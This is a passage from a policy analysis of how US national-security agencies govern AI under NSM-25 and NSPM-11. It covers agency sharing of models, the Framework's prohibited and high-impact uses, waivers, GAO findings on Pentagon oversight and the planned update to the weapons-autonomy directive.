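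Classification makes it difficult for agencies to share models. If the CIA trains a shared model further on its own reports, the model may repeat parts of them to a user elsewhere who is not cleared to read them. Agencies can share the original model and keep their own versions apart, but they lose some of the savings. Separate budgets are another obstacle, because an agency that buys chips for everyone has to persuade the others to pay their share. Agencies also work under different rules on personal data. A record that the FBI can lawfully search may be off limits to a military analyst, even if both use the same model.

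NSM-25 directed the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to address coordination by issuing or revising guidance "on an ongoing basis". The guidance had to recommend common practices, align agencies' policies, and help the department and the intelligence agencies warn one another when a contractor's AI system proved risky. Because NSM-25 set no due date and named no specific document, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the two had complied.

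The shared systems with the best public evidence belong to the Department of Defense. Its chief technology officer said that GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, though a count of users includes people who tried the platform only once. Vincent describes rapid growth this year in military use of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations.

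Advana, the department's shared data platform, began in 2021 as an accounting tool. By 2023 it had over 72,000 users, more than it was designed to handle. In 2024 the department paused development and planned to rebuild the platform through a ten-year set of contracts worth up to $15 billion. The 2025 cuts then removed two of its top architects and much of the supporting staff, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). The article reports a loss of nearly 60 percent of workers, but it is unclear whether that figure covers the whole AI office or only the Advana team.

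In July 2025 the department put the contracts on hold. Officials told Defense One that some commands had begun keeping their data to themselves again. According to the article, the department could not simply buy a replacement, because it needed experts who knew where its data were and could get each source through security review. The department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". Even so, Advana is the clearest case in which a shortage of skilled staff held back a shared system, and early-career recruits could not quickly replace the architects who left.

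None of these platforms shows that NSM-25's orders on sharing worked. Maven and Advana predate the memorandum, and a platform inside one department avoids many of the problems of sharing between departments. NSPM-11 addresses that harder task by requiring the intelligence director, the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency to "initiate" joint exchanges of data and models for shared missions by 3 October 2026. Users must be able to reach the exchanges from several enclaves, which are separately secured parts of a network. NSPM-11 does not specify who will pay for the exchanges, and it leaves existing limits on each agency's authority in place.

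### Working with allies

The Department of Defense's study of joint AI work with allies was due on 23 March 2025. NSM-25 did not require the department to publish the study or to start a joint project if the findings were favourable. Many of the obstacles to sharing AI systems between American agencies also arise between countries. A model trained on classified American data may itself be classified, and an ally's network may not be approved to hold it. NSM-25 also directed the department and the intelligence agencies to consider barriers to sharing models with allies when they revised their AI policies.

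NSPM-11 does not renew the study. Its main task involving allies concerns rival countries' AI. The State Department must develop a strategy for working with partners against the threats that American intelligence identifies, and for sharing the findings where appropriate. This task has no deadline.

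## Approving and supervising the use of AI

An agency with a model and the staff and hardware to run it must still decide which uses to allow and who will supervise them. NSM-25 ordered a review of existing legal rules and added a new rulebook, the Framework.

### Do safeguards speed adoption or slow it down?

Sullivan and CSIS both argued that staff hold back when they do not know what is allowed. The idea predates NSM-25. According to GAO, the Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for Responsible AI, a programme meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy, presented trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption.

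Trump's White House took the opposite view, saying in its fact sheet that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption". A two-month assessment can delay a system's adoption by two months, and additional rules may increase the worry of staff who already fear breaking them.

The same rules can speed up some projects and slow down others. An analyst who wants to use AI to summarise foreign newspapers benefits from knowing that this is allowed and has little extra to do, while a team building a tool to identify terrorist suspects faces a dozen new duties. The net effect depends on how many projects are like the second and how long the duties take.

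### The review of legal and privacy rules

Section 4.1(g) directed the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to review their legal, privacy and civil liberties rules and, where appropriate, to "seek to develop or revise" policies on AI. The White House text lists eight matters for them to consider, including classification, inaccurate outputs, threats to the integrity of intelligence analysis and possible conflicts with international obligations.

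The first item on the list, models trained on personal information about Americans, may be the hardest. Suppose a privacy rule requires an agency to delete a record after five years. An official can delete the record, but a model trained on it contains no separate copy to remove and may still reproduce parts of it. The agency could retrain the model without the record, which is expensive, or decide that the rule does not apply to models. NSM-25 left that choice to the agencies. The same item also covers information that agencies buy from commercial sources.

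The Justice Department also had to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI. Neither the review nor the guidance had a deadline, so an agency still working on its policies in 2026 would not have been late.

### Banned uses and high-impact uses

Section 4.2 made the heads of covered agencies responsible for reducing nine kinds of risk, from physical harm to leaks of training data. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out a procedure for doing this. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office covered AI outside national security systems.

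The procedure began by prohibiting nine uses of AI. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on whether a person may enter the United States, or use it to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff. Two bans, on suppressing free speech and on discrimination, covered only "unlawful" conduct and so added little to existing law.

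For any other use, the agency had to decide whether it was high-impact, meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. The Framework also listed seven activities, such as classifying a person as a national security threat, that agencies had to presume were high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. This was a lower threshold than being a principal basis for the decision. The Framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

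High-impact systems, including those already in use, had to meet a dozen minimum practices from 22 April 2025, the day departments' own guidance was due. Each covered agency had until 23 December 2024 to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board of senior officials from fields such as cybersecurity, law, budgeting and privacy. Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, with the benefits and risks of each.

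### Ranking travellers for extra screening

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a model on its classified network that scores everyone booked on a flight to the United States. Border officers then question the highest-scoring travellers at length.

The agency would first check the list of prohibited uses. The ranking passes this check if an officer decides who enters, but the Framework would prohibit a system that automatically refused the top hundred travellers. The agency also could not single people out "based solely on" their exercise of protected rights, such as attending a protest. Because of the word "solely", a model that combined protest attendance with travel history might pass.

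The ranking would probably count as high-impact. If officers use it to choose whom to question, it is a principal basis for their decision, and long questioning or refusal of entry can affect a person's liberty. The agency might reply that the score only sets priorities and does not label anyone a threat. The Framework did not explain how an agency could rebut the presumption, and the agency itself made the judgement.

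The agency must then test the model and show that it does the job better than the alternatives and that its benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Suppose a million people arrive in a month and ten of them are real threats. The model flags 10,000 people and catches nine of the ten. Choosing 10,000 travellers at random would catch, on average, one threat every ten months, so the model is far better than chance. Yet 9,991 of the people it flags are harmless. With so few real threats, the agency would also struggle to measure how many the model misses.

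The agency must check where the model's data came from and whether the model performs much worse for some demographic groups. It must train the officers who use the model, including on how it fails, so that they do not treat a high score as proof. Where feasible, a reviewer who did not help develop the system must evaluate it and make the results available to the Governance Board. The agency continues to monitor the system after deployment.

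No single official had to sign every approval. The Framework required approval by "appropriate officials" and left each agency to name them. A waiver was different, because only the Chief AI Officer could grant one, after consulting privacy and civil-liberties officials or other relevant staff. The officer had to put in writing that following a practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
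- create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security

The first ground might apply if the demographic tests required the agency to collect data on travellers' ethnicity, which it would not otherwise hold. The officer could invoke the second if the agency learned of a planned attack before finishing the tests. A waiver could last up to a year and be renewed, but it could not authorise a prohibited use such as automatic refusal of entry.

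The minimum practices required agencies to notify federal employees when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their jobs, and to give them a way to dispute it where practicable. The practices did not require the same for travellers, so those who were flagged might never learn of the model.

### Objections to secrecy, self-policing and waivers

Civil-liberties groups criticised the rules from the start. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in October 2024 against leaving national security agencies to police themselves. In the example, the agency that wants the ranking also decides whether it is high-impact, tests it and approves it. Even the independent reviewer can be a colleague from another office. The official who grants waivers is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and the Framework set no limit on how often a waiver could be renewed.

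The government answered the objection about waivers mostly with reporting rules. Chief AI Officers could not delegate the power to grant waivers. They had to report each waiver to agency leaders immediately and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and they had to review every waiver each year. Privacy officers had to include waivers in reports that go to Congress under a 2007 law, so some of the supervision came from outside the executive branch.

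The Framework required the Department of Defense and the intelligence director to publish an unclassified count of waivers every year, one of the few publications that the scheme made compulsory. The count would show how often agencies set safeguards aside, but not which safeguards or for what purpose. Oversight officials also had to publish their annual reports, but only as far as secrecy and the law allowed, which left agencies much of the discretion that critics objected to.

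### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The best public evidence on supervision is a GAO report of 14 October 2026 on Responsible AI at the Department of Defense. It is only indirect evidence on the Framework, because GAO assessed the department against its own principles and plans, which predate NSM-25.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten were the five main military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The Framework's minimum practices had taken effect shortly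 before.

Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. When asked about individual projects, however, four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.

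The Framework required risk assessment and regular monitoring for high-impact AI in national security systems. The answers GAO received would suggest a breach only if the projects fell into that category, and some may not have. Ten projects also cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. Even so, it is a bad sign that three respondents did not know about monitoring, since GAO had asked each component about only one project.

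Some of the problems the components described would also have made the Framework hard to follow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. The Framework let an agency that could not see the training data rely on the supplier's description of it, but the supplier had to provide a useful one.

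The department's coordinating body for this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that included the day the Framework's minimum practices took effect. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

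The oversight office was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The reorganisation began in August 2025, when the department moved its AI office under the research and engineering chief. The head of the AI office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

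GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing problem. The department agreed to both in an email, and EconoTimes reported ten days later that both were still open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which now includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military use. Such policies were the issue in the dispute with Anthropic. A project could therefore become more "responsible" by dropping a supplier's restriction, without any extra testing.

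The department's Chief Digital and AI Office links to the Framework as a resource on a self-assessment page, next to questions about security risks, monitoring and who authorises deployment. This suggests that the office wanted project teams to consult the Framework, though it does not show how many did. The link also falls well short of the departmental guidance that NSM-25 required.

### The renamed office's website

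The Super Intelligence Office removed the names of most senior staff and basic details of its structure and priorities from its website. Vincent reported that department spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the department had appointed as the system's programme director only that summer, no longer held the post.

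Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, accepted that new teams reorganise but said that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was a real risk of misuse. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the department says publicly that it changed the office's name and not its mission, and that existing programmes continue. This does not explain why the office removed the names. Their removal makes it harder for members of Congress, contractors and military users to find out who is responsible when a system fails, though it is not evidence that any safeguard has lapsed.

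### The rules after June 2026

NSPM-11 replaces the Framework's detailed procedure with accountable commanders and a general requirement that AI be reliable and controllable. It defines a controllable system as one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor and correct as needed. The definition sets no threshold, such as how quickly an operator must be able to intervene.

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. The director of the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, had until 3 September 2026 to issue a governance policy with implementation and reporting requirements. By 3 October, the National Security Agency and the intelligence director had to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials for review. A joint strategy on AI risk management and baseline security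 practices was due the same day.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether officials met these deadlines. NSPM-11 does not require publication of the governance policy. Officials could have met the October deadline for the testing methods by sending the reviewers an unpublished draft.

The governance policy should match the rules for civilian systems as far as appropriate, and NSPM-11 names the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 as a model. The Trump administration issued that memorandum in April 2025 and kept a category of high-impact AI, with minimum practices that can be waived. The new policy could therefore restore much of the procedure that Trump had just rescinded.

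It is less clear which rules applied in the meantime. The Framework was almost certainly part of the "associated guidance" that NSPM-11 rescinded, because NSM-25 ordered its creation and officials issued the two together. Departments' own guidance under section 4.2 might have been part of it too. But NSPM-11 orders agencies to update their existing policies once the new guidance is out, which implies that at least some of them stayed in force. Statutes, constitutional limits and older policies such as Directive 3000.09 did not depend on NSM-25. In the traveller example, discrimination that was illegal on 4 June was still illegal on 6 June, but the agency may no longer have had to test for it.

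### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in 2023. NSPM-11 required another update by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. The 2012 and 2023 versions are public, so a published update would be good evidence that the department had carried out the order.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, written before the deadline, a department official said that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. The 2023 text is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing an area and a type of target, then letting the weapon select what to hit.

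Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering for the update, and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Gallego feared that the department would move too fast and take humans out of decisions to kill. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Horowitz, who worked on the previous update, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human judgement in the use of force.

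A Senate defense bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks. The bill does not specify those levels, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

The directive also leaves a gap because it governs weapons, and a language model that suggests targets to human planners is not itself a weapon. The Framework's rule on casualty estimates partly filled this gap until June 2026, but it did not guarantee sound data. Early in the war with Iran, while the Framework was in force, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not establish that AI selected the target.

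### Continuity or lost protections?

The table compares the Framework with the public text of NSPM-11.

| Matter | The Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including final decisions on entry to the country | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact AI | A definition, seven presumed cases and a dozen minimum practices | No test of its own; a governance policy to follow |
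| Testing | Realistic tests before use, with independent evaluation where practicable | A general duty to test; standard methods to follow |
| Waivers | Exceptions to safeguards, for up to a year | Exceptions to the ban on certain suppliers, for up to a year |
| Records | Yearly inventory and public count of waivers | Reporting requirements left to the governance policy |

Horowitz's judgement of "more continuity than change" fits the broad aims, since both presidents wanted fast adoption and lawful, reliable systems. The same Council on Foreign Relations article describes NSPM-11 as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted decisively from governance to speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) goes further and dismisses the memorandum's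 commitments to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

EPIC has the stronger case on specific rules. NSPM-11's public text has no equivalent of the bans on inferring religion from biometric data or on removing humans from nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 does ban unlawful surveillance, but this adds as little to existing law as the Framework's bans on unlawful conduct did. If the governance policy followed M-25-21 closely, however, agencies would again have to identify and test high-impact AI, and the lasting loss would be smaller than EPIC's headline suggests.

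The White House's complaint about "ideological mandates" may refer to two of the many duties the Framework gave Chief AI Officers, which were to "promote equity and inclusion" in governance and to favour uses of AI that advance "equitable outcomes".
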